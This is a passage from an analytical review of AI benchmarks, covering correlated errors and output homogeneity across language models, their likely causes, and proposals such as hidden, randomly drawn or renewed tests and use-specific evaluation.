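Kim and colleagues measured correlated errors using the published answers of 71 models on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University, and 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard. Each model had answered more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two models picked the same wrong answer.

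When two models both answered a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random choices among them would match 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, the models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

Models from the same company agreed with each other more than models from different companies did, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. The researchers also estimate that two models that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree about 13 points more on HELM and 5 points more on Hugging Face, even if they come from different companies.

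This measure leaves out how often two models fail together. It has no value at all for P and R in the invented test, who never do, and it can be high for two models that rarely do. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure that covers every question in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + \frac{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}{m-1}.$$

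Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree by chance if they had accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, erred independently, and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options among $m$ choices. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not only its final answer. With four options, two models that are each right 95% of the time would agree on about 90% of questions by chance, and two that are each right 60% of the time would agree on about 41%. The formula corrects for this difference. In the invented test, P and Q score the maximum of 1, while P and R score −0.29 because they agree less often than expected by chance.

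Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models, which they divided into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group, so that similarities between one company's models wouldn't count. Mistakes were more alike among more accurate models, and the trend held within each category of both tests.

Correlated errors also distort benchmarks that use an AI judge. In one study, Qwen2.5-72B judged written answers without an answer key. It accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model scored 51%. All nine judges in the study gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy.

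A vote among several models is less useful when the models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model got 90.5% right.

### Shared mistakes that come from the questions

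Random guessing is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. People who don't know the capital of Australia are much more likely to say Sydney than Darwin, but this shared error doesn't show that they learned geography from the same book. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to being right and that better models may choose them more often.

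The level of agreement expected by chance can also be miscalculated. In *ADAGE* (2026), a test of reasoning about proverbs, 14 models did little better than guessing in Amharic, but those that failed on a question still tended to pick the same wrong option. The measure of this convergence exceeded 0.50, compared with 0.33 for an even spread over three options. But random choices are rarely spread evenly. If ten models chose among three options at random, the most popular option would get 49% of their choices on average. The Amharic result is therefore weak evidence that the models have anything in common.

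*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) takes this effect into account. The 37 models it tested all got the same 160 MMLU-Pro questions wrong. If they had chosen at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular wrong answer to a question. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, so on many questions the models clearly agreed more than they would have by chance.

Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any claim of excess agreement depends on what one assumes independent models would do, and on which models and questions one includes. Suppose two models each get 80% of a test right. If every question is equally hard, independent models would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions. But suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each has a 60% chance on each of the rest. This share rises to 76%, even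 though the models' errors are still independent on every question. A researcher who ignored difficulty would count the extra eight percentage points as a sign of monoculture.

Mistakes in the answer key could make better models look more alike. Suppose the key is wrong for 30 of 1,000 questions. Two weak models might both be marked wrong on 300 questions, at most a tenth of which would be faulty. Two strong models might both be marked wrong on only 60, and half of those could be questions they had both answered correctly. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain their trend, but faulty keys might still contribute to it.

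### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so researchers have to compare the text of the answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) chose 100 requests that people had made to a chatbot, such as one for a social-media motto. They studied more than 70 models and reported on 25 in detail. Each model answered every request 50 times, with settings that encourage variety. The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum.

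When a single model answered the same request several times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". For each request, Jiang and colleagues also pooled the answers from all 25 models and took the 50 most similar. These came from about eight models on average, though all 50 should have come from one model if each had its own distinct way of answering.

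Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* The original paper uses the similarity of randomly paired answers, 0.1 to 0.2, as a baseline. Most of those pairs answer different requests, so they would differ no matter who wrote them. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that gave different ideas for the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

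Much, but not all, of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request. The original study's pairs exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 newer models and found a similar level of repetition within single models.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two clusters in a plot of the answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label answers from 43 of the original models, and found a river in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. One dominant idea and many rare ones are arguably more uniform than two clusters.

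However, people have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, and neither study has human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some but suspected that most of their participants had used a language model. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites a study by Wenger and Kenett that did compare models with people. On standard creativity tests, the models' responses were much more alike than people's, even after the researchers allowed for differences in the responses' structure.

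Users can also reduce some of the sameness by changing their prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But many more answers were unclassifiable, so some of the new variety may have been obscurity.

### Whether models are becoming more alike

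*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 freely available models from five families, with one release from each in 2024, 2025 and 2026. When the researchers represented each whole answer as a list of numbers, as Jiang and colleagues had done, the distance between models fell by 10% over the period, but it rose by 9.6% when they matched answers sentence by sentence.

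The second measure, sentence matching, is probably better. In a separate test, people rated how similar pairs of answers were in meaning, and their ratings correlated at 0.61 with sentence matching and 0.42 with the whole-answer method. Two answers about saving money can be close in general meaning even if one recommends a budget and the other a cheaper flat.

The researchers used 25 measures, including vocabulary, length and the use of lists. The distance between models clearly changed on 21 of them, and it grew on 14 of those. This count weights a change in closing phrases the same as a change in content, and models became more alike in features that readers notice, such as lists and paragraphs. The count is still the best evidence against a general convergence. Each model's own answers became more repetitive on most measures over the same years, so a user may now gain more by asking a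 second model than by asking the same one twice. The study covers mostly small models, and larger commercial ones may have changed differently.

### What else could make models alike

AI systems could also be alike for reasons other than shared benchmarks. Developers train on much of the same web text, use similar network designs, and sometimes train on text that other models wrote. They may also tune their models on similar preferences. Each of these explanations leads to different predictions.

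| Shared cause | What researchers should find if it matters |
|---|---|
| Web text | Models agree even before developers fine-tune them |
| Network design | Models with different designs agree less |
| Other models' outputs | A model agrees most with the models whose text it trained on |
| Preference data | Agreement rises when developers tune models on preferences |
| Benchmarks | Models tuned to the same tests agree more than equally good models tuned to different tests |

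The evidence for web text is the most direct. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested three base models from different developers. They gave each model the opening of a helpful reply ("Sure! Happy to help") and let it complete a metaphor. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while OLMo and Qwen most often compared it to a thief.

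Fortier and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama base model on about a thousand examples, including one metaphor for each topic. A metaphor that the model already used most often became more common. The model didn't learn an unusual one, such as time as a sandwich, until the researchers repeated the example five to seven times. They conclude that fine-tuning reveals and strengthens habits from pretraining. The experiments cover metaphors on only five topics. How often a comparison appeared in the training text also didn't by itself predict which one a model would use most.

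Models could also make similar errors because they were trained on similar web text, if some errors arise in pretraining, as Kalai and colleagues argue. But the effect of similar text is hard to separate from the effect of benchmarks, because developers use benchmark scores to decide which web pages to keep. Two models might both have learned a lot of school science because the web is full of it, or because both developers used the same science test to filter their text.

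Results conflict on whether network design affects how similar models' errors are. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed about 8 points more if they shared an architecture than if they didn't. Goel and colleagues made a preliminary comparison with Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, and concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models' errors diverge. Few leading models allow such a comparison, because transformers had already displaced most rival designs when Fishman and Hancox-Li wrote in 2022.

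Systems that share a component can also share errors. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared systems that answer questions about speech, and those built on the same language model gave the same wrong answers more often than those built on different ones. Outsiders can't always tell what two systems share. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, but they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. One model may have been trained on the other's outputs, or both may have a common origin, but the answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

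Preference tuning seems to make models' open-ended answers more alike. Qiu and colleagues followed two model families, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through the later stages of training. The distance between the families' answers fell from 0.252 to 0.172 during preference tuning, then to 0.164 during reinforcement learning with automatic checks. This last stage most resembles practice for a benchmark, yet it accounts for less than a tenth of the total fall. However, both families come from the Allen Institute for AI, so they may have become more alike because one team used similar preference data for both.

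### The case for benchmarks as a cause

None of these studies isolates the effect of shared benchmarks on models' errors or on their open-ended answers. Goel and colleagues leave open what caused the trend they found, and Jiang and colleagues say a full causal analysis was beyond their study's scope. Kim and colleagues controlled for company, architecture and size, but not for which benchmarks a developer had targeted.

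The finding that high-scoring models share more errors fits three explanations equally well. Developers may have tuned these models hardest to the same tests, the models may have learned more from the same web text, or they may fail only on questions with one very tempting wrong answer.

Researchers could separate some of these causes by training small models that differ in one respect at a time. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) uses a design of this kind. It trains models with several architectures on each of two collections of text, an encyclopaedia and a mixture that includes speech to children. It also trains small models with and without larger ones as teachers. The same approach could work for benchmarks if researchers also varied the target test.

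Experiments described earlier come close to testing whether shared benchmarks give models similar strengths. When Apple's researchers trained models on web pages resembling HellaSwag or MMLU, the models did better on the targeted test and worse on the other. Two developers with the same target would therefore probably get models with more similar strengths than two with different targets. Guanhua Zhang and colleagues' experiment also supports this, because after equal practice their models differed mainly in overall ability and less in their particular strengths.

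Researchers could also use Apple's models for a first test of whether shared benchmarks lead to shared errors. They could check whether two models with the same target benchmark give the same wrong answers more often than two equally accurate models with different targets. The models' training data came from the same web crawl, so differences in the data available to developers would be unlikely to explain a gap.

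## Ways to change the incentives benchmarks create

Some remedies fix one step of the feedback loop. Giving every model the same practice before a test makes scores easier to compare, penalizing wrong answers discourages guessing, and reserving conference space for work without benchmark scores could protect neglected ideas. Other proposals try to change developers' reasons for tuning to a benchmark by altering what they know about the test, how long that knowledge is useful, or how much buyers rely on the result.

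### Hiding the questions

A private test set keeps the questions out of training data. But developers usually know what kind of task it contains, so they can still train models on similar tasks. They can also submit many versions of a model and keep the one that scores highest, unless the organisers limit what each submission reveals.

Hiding a test can also change what it measures, because the hidden questions may differ from the public ones. Dave and colleagues explored this possibility in a simulated AI market. Six companies develop models with six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work. Each of 13 benchmarks weights these abilities differently, as does each of 51 customer groups, according to its needs. The companies never see the benchmarks' exact weights. Over 40 rounds, they divide up their budgets, look at their scores and revise their guesses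 about what the benchmarks reward. The companies use a language model to make these decisions in some runs and fixed rules in others.

For each benchmark, the researchers measured the gap between a company's published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best matched that benchmark. When a language model ran the companies, switching from public to private tests narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning. The gap widened on those three in all ten runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

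The Clinical Reasoning benchmark gives knowledge 65% of its weight, but the 13 benchmarks together give more weight to reasoning (about 26%) than to knowledge (about 16%), so the companies had built models that were better at reasoning. Scores rose when the hidden version of the test moved some of the weight from knowledge to reasoning.

Suppose a test covers only reasoning and knowledge, and a model scores 80 on reasoning and 50 on knowledge. The public version weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%, which gives the model 60.5. A hidden version with equal weights gives it 65. The score is 4.5 points higher, but a doctor who needs medical knowledge gets no more of it from the model. On a test of something the companies are good at, a similar shift gives more weight to weaker abilities and lowers the score, which narrows the gap if the score was too high.

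Very little of this came from changes in what the companies built. In the runs with fixed rules, 93% to 96% of the change in the gap came from scoring the same abilities with different weights. Dave and colleagues didn't repeat this breakdown for the other runs, where companies may have reacted more. Still, the simulation provides hardly any evidence that secrecy makes developers train for broader abilities.

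The results also depend on the weights the researchers chose for both customers and benchmarks. When they started the simulation with a test of specialist knowledge already in use, Clinical and Legal Reasoning no longer widened in the runs with fixed rules. When the simulated hidden tests kept the public weights, the consistent pattern disappeared. The researchers write that the simulation "predicts no real market", and they haven't tested whether any real benchmark's hidden questions differ from its public ones in this way. Organisers of a real test could check this by having specialists compare what the two sets of questions require.

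### Drawing the test at random

A company that knows a private test covers mathematics and programming can still neglect everything else. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, proposes making the subject of the test uncertain too. It analyses a game between an evaluator, who wants models to do well at everything society needs, and a developer, who wants a high score. The evaluator announces how it will choose the tasks, but chooses them only after the developer has trained a model.

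If the evaluator always uses the same published tasks, the developer's best plan is to train for those tasks. If it draws one task at random, the developer does best by choosing the model $\theta$ that maximises

$$\sum_f p(f)\,s_f(\theta),$$

where $s_f(\theta)$ is the model's score on task $f$ and $p(f)$ is the developer's estimate of the chance that $f$ comes up.

Suppose users care equally about four kinds of work, but the evaluator has tests for only two. As in the earlier model of divided effort, the developer has 100 units of effort, and its ability at each kind of work is the square root of the effort it spends on it. If the tests are published, it spends 50 units on each of the two tested kinds, and its average ability across all four is about 3.5. If it believes any of the four could be tested, it spends 25 on each, and the average is 5.

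The evaluator has improved the system's work even on tasks it can't test, because the developer doesn't know it can't test them. Truong and colleagues prove that society loses little when the developer accurately estimates how important each task is. But the developer still has no reason to train for a need it overlooks, or for one it correctly guesses nobody has a test for.

The effect also wears off. If all four kinds of work were equally likely to come up, ten draws from the same two would happen only about one time in a thousand. A developer that saw this would conclude the other two were not on the test and stop working on them.

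The evaluator can reveal less by drawing fewer tasks each round, but this makes the scores noisier. For a simple case with $N$ possible tasks and $k$ drawn per round, Truong and colleagues derive an upper limit on society's loss. After $t$ rounds, the limit is $kt/(kt+N)$ of its maximum. The table assumes 400 possible tasks and a model whose scores on them have a standard deviation of 20 points.

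| Tasks drawn per round | Standard error of the score | Limit on loss after 25 rounds | Limit on loss after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 6% of maximum | 20% of maximum |
| 4 | 10 points | 20% | 50% |
| 16 | 5 points | 50% | 80% |

The actual loss could be much smaller than these limits, but there is still a conflict. A weekly leaderboard that drew one task at a time would be hard for developers to predict but nearly useless to a buyer.

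Truong and colleagues propose that the evaluator keep adding the kinds of task it had missed, using sources such as users' complaints. They simulated 200 rounds with 400 questions from MMLU-Pro and an evaluator that at first knew only questions involving four of eight underlying skills. The loss kept growing without corrections, but with them it rose for a while and then fell. The skills came from a statistical analysis of 48 real models' answers, but the developer was a mathematical model that always made the best choice. Real evaluators may also find it hard to correct their tests quickly. HELM, the Stanford leaderboard, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

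### Renewing the questions

LiveCodeBench, the third most common benchmark in the 2025 launch announcements, uses publication dates instead of secrecy to rule out memorised answers. It takes problems from weekly programming contests and records when each one appeared (*LiveCodeBench*, 2024). It then scores a model only on problems published after the model's training data ends.

The problems' dates can also expose leaks. DeepSeek-Instruct did considerably worse on problems from September 2023 onwards, the month of its release, and GPT-4o did worse on problems from November 2023, when its training data ended. Each drop began at a date tied to that model, which would be a coincidence if harder problems were the cause.

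New contest problems, however, leave developers with the same incentive to train for contests. Truong and colleagues' analysis implies that the organisers would have to add different kinds of programming work to encourage broader training.

Benchmark maintainers also have to keep adding new problems, and researchers have to use the latest version. *USA* (2026), a September 2026 paper on training methods, describes LiveCodeBench as "continuously updated" but uses a version whose newest problems date from April 2025. A model trained on more recent data could have seen all of them. This shows that a benchmark can keep its reputation for fresh problems while researchers use old ones, though it doesn't prove that the updates have stopped.

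*Dynabench* (2021) introduced a platform of the same name that renews a test by having people try to write examples that a live model gets wrong. Someone might discover, for example, that a model reads the film review "I can't recommend it highly enough" as a complaint. Developers can train the next model on such examples, and people then look for new mistakes, which can become hard to find. In an earlier project of this kind, crowd workers in the later rounds produced a confirmed mistake in fewer than one in ten attempts.

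Benchmarks built by having people attack a model give developers a reason to fix weaknesses, but the weaknesses are those of the model that was attacked. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), which examines language tests, warns that people may concentrate on a few properties of that model and fill the data with rare cases. A customer who uses a model to process reviews might gain more from one that handles ordinary reviews slightly better.

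There is also a mathematical limit on this kind of renewal. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, modelled the cycle as follows:

1. Developers train a model that has an error rate of $\varepsilon$ on the data collected so far.
2. People find the cases that the model gets wrong.
3. The organisers mix those cases into the data, and developers train the next model.

At the end, the models from all the rounds vote on each answer. After three rounds, the vote is wrong only if at least two of the three models make the same mistake, so the error falls to roughly $\varepsilon^2$, or about 0.25% if $\varepsilon$ is 5%. But Shirali and colleagues prove that in some cases no number of further rounds brings the error below $\varepsilon^2/8$, or about 0.03% for the same $\varepsilon$.

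Progress stalls because new models can fail on examples that earlier ones got right. Once the data consist of 20 equal batches, a model could fail every example in one early batch and still meet a target error rate of 5%.

Wrong labels cause more trouble in a benchmark that collects models' apparent mistakes for its next round than in a fixed test. Suppose 300 of 10,000 examples have labels chosen by coin toss, and a model gets 1% of the other 9,700 wrong. It will make 97 real mistakes and disagree with about 150 of the random labels, so roughly 60% of the cases added to the next round will be noise, which no model can learn to predict. For fixed tests, *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a summary of research at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, cites a proof that noisy labels don't prevent a benchmark from ranking models reliably.

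Shirali and colleagues also simulated the cycle with photographs and with pairs of sentences, and the error stopped falling before it reached zero, although a perfect solution existed. A more complex design with nine rounds can reduce the error to roughly $\varepsilon^3$, but it is harder to organise. No project they knew of had run for more than 20 rounds.

The proof is less damaging to renewed benchmarks than it may sound, because it concerns the worst case and an error of 0.03% would be good enough for most purposes. It also doesn't apply to LiveCodeBench, which takes new problems from contests whether or not models fail on them.

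### Testing for a particular use

Developers would have less reason to chase public scores if buyers relied on them less. In September 2024, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against using them (*More than Marketing?*, 2024). All of them found benchmarks useful for comparing models, but they disagreed about what they could conclude from a better score.

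Academics mostly want to know whether a new method beats an old one, so a better score was often enough for them. "The goal in academia is to just push the number higher", one doctoral student said.

People who worked on products or policy needed to know whether a model was good enough to use. A ranking can't establish that, because the best of five medical models may still be dangerous. A low score could stop a project, but it took more than a high score to get a model released. One software developer had never seen anybody make a launch decision because of a benchmark. An engineer compared scores to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but poor for comparing two people's health.

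Interviewees also trusted a test more when it closely resembled the job the system would do. People who built speech-recognition systems were fairly satisfied with counting wrongly transcribed words, since their products transcribe speech. A doctoral student who worked on medical AI found that scores on multiple-choice questions were a poor guide to a model's performance in the clinic. Several interviewees were building their own tests, some with specialists who wrote the questions and the marking criteria. At one company, no benchmark suited the customers' data, so the staff checked the model's output by hand.

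If many buyers tested models this way, developers would face something like Truong and colleagues' random draw. A company that wanted to sell to a thousand hospitals couldn't see or predict all of their tests, so it would do best to make its model good at hospital work in general. Unlike a single evaluator's pool of tasks, these tests would also change as the hospitals' needs changed.

A small clinic can't afford to build a good test, and Hardy and colleagues report that product and policy staff often found even their own organisations' benchmarks inadequate. Buyers may also use public scores to choose which models to try. And if product teams already make their final decisions on other grounds, much of the pressure to raise scores must come from investors, journalists and other researchers, whom a clinic's private test wouldn't affect. The study had 19 interviewees, nearly all of them men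 and some recruited through personal contacts, so it can't show how common these views are.

In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo uses the interviews to explain why critics and defenders of benchmarks talk past each other. (Koyejo also worked on the interviews, the simulated market and the model of random tests.) Researchers need a compass, a benchmark that ranks models correctly even if their scores are off. ImageNet was a good compass because testing the models on new photographs lowered their accuracy by 11 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed their order. A hospital or a regulator needs a certificate, a benchmark whose scores are meaningful in themselves.

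Koyejo adds that a team that misreads a benchmark while developing a model wastes its own training run, whereas wrongly certifying a model can harm patients who had no say in the test. A hospital can try out a model before buying it. Regulators often can't, so they need public evidence that lets them compare models and that companies can't easily manipulate.

### What secrecy and renewal cost

Private benchmarks are harder to audit, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge. FutureHouse could challenge answers in Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI could find faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, because both could examine the items. If only the organisers can examine a benchmark's items, a faulty question may lower every model's score for years.

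In the working paper *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) propose that organisers keep current questions secret but publish their methods, the qualifications of the people who write and check the questions, and the results of checks for leaks. An institution independent of the companies would run the test. This arrangement does best in their mathematical model, but only because the model assumes that publishing the questions weakens a test and publishing the procedures strengthens it. The proposal is sensible anyway, and organisers could also release questions after retiring them, which would let outsiders find mistakes that would otherwise stay hidden.

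Renewing benchmarks costs money, and Esposito and Zhang expect it to cost more as models improve, because fewer people will be able to write questions that separate the best models. They support this with data on more than 1,000 professionals who found work through micro1, a company that supplies experts to train and evaluate AI. All of them earned at least about as much as in their main jobs, and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. The data show that difficult work costs more, at least at a company that sells such work, but not how quickly the cost of a good benchmark will rise.

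Whoever pays for a benchmark gets only part of the benefit, since buyers, regulators and rival companies can all use the results. Esposito and Zhang therefore expect private organisations to spend too little on good tests, and argue for public funding.

Renewing the questions also means that scores from different dates can't be compared directly. Suppose model A gets 70% on the spring questions and model B gets 64% on the autumn questions. If A would get only 58% on the autumn questions, B is six points better despite its lower score. Organisers can check this by testing A again, as long as its developer still offers it. With a fixed test such as MNIST, anyone can compare a new system with one from 1998 without rerunning the old one.

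### Who controls the test

These remedies give more power to whoever runs the test, who must choose the hidden questions, set the odds of a random draw and decide when a question is too old. Developers and the public can't easily dispute these choices when they can't see them.

Branford and Kraft think benchmarks already concentrate too much power, drawing on the philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of oppression. Researchers need good scores to win recognition, so they work toward goals others have set. A small laboratory's improvements add to the field's shared progress, but mainly rich companies have the computing power and customers to profit from them. Branford and Kraft call this exploitation. They also argue that the system excludes researchers who can't afford to compete, and that even those who can have little say over the rules.

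People who use AI systems can lose too. Most popular language-model benchmarks test only English, so paying for training data in Swahili doesn't raise a developer's scores. A model can therefore be ranked the best in the world while performing poorly in languages that many people speak. Branford and Kraft don't think most researchers intend harm, but they call the injustice avoidable because powerful companies could change the system and haven't.

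They propose instead to evaluate systems for specific uses. Organisers would repeat the evaluations regularly, affected communities could dispute what counts as a good answer, and regulators would provide the places and infrastructure. They also argue that opening a site like Arena to everybody isn't enough, because companies still decide the format of the votes and use the results to improve their own products.

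Defenders of shared tests can answer that outsiders had even less power when DARPA funded people by reputation, and that public contests later gave unfashionable methods a way to win. Branford and Kraft's point about cost weakens this reply, since few groups could now afford to train a winning model. They don't accept this expense as necessary for progress, because they think benchmarks helped define progress in a way that favours expensive systems.

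If every community used local tests with different questions and standards, a regulator would struggle to tell which of two models was safer, and Koyejo argues that regulators need comparable evidence more than anyone else. Branford and Kraft accept that science needs some shared standards. It would be reasonable to use a common test for hazards that are much the same everywhere, and local tests for matters such as whether a model gives useful legal advice in Swahili.

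Esposito and Zhang share the worry about power, but would deal with it by making the institution that runs the test independent of the companies it evaluates. They also want sustained public or semi-public funding. This would help, although a government that pays for a test may also favour some companies.

Running a test also gives an organisation little power if companies can ignore it, as they can with most benchmarks today. Even an excellent hidden test from an independent institution could change nothing, because a company that expected a poor result could decline to take it. A new test would probably need the backing of a funder, a regulator or a large buyer, as DARPA's contests did, and that backer would then have much of the power that Branford and Kraft want to share out.
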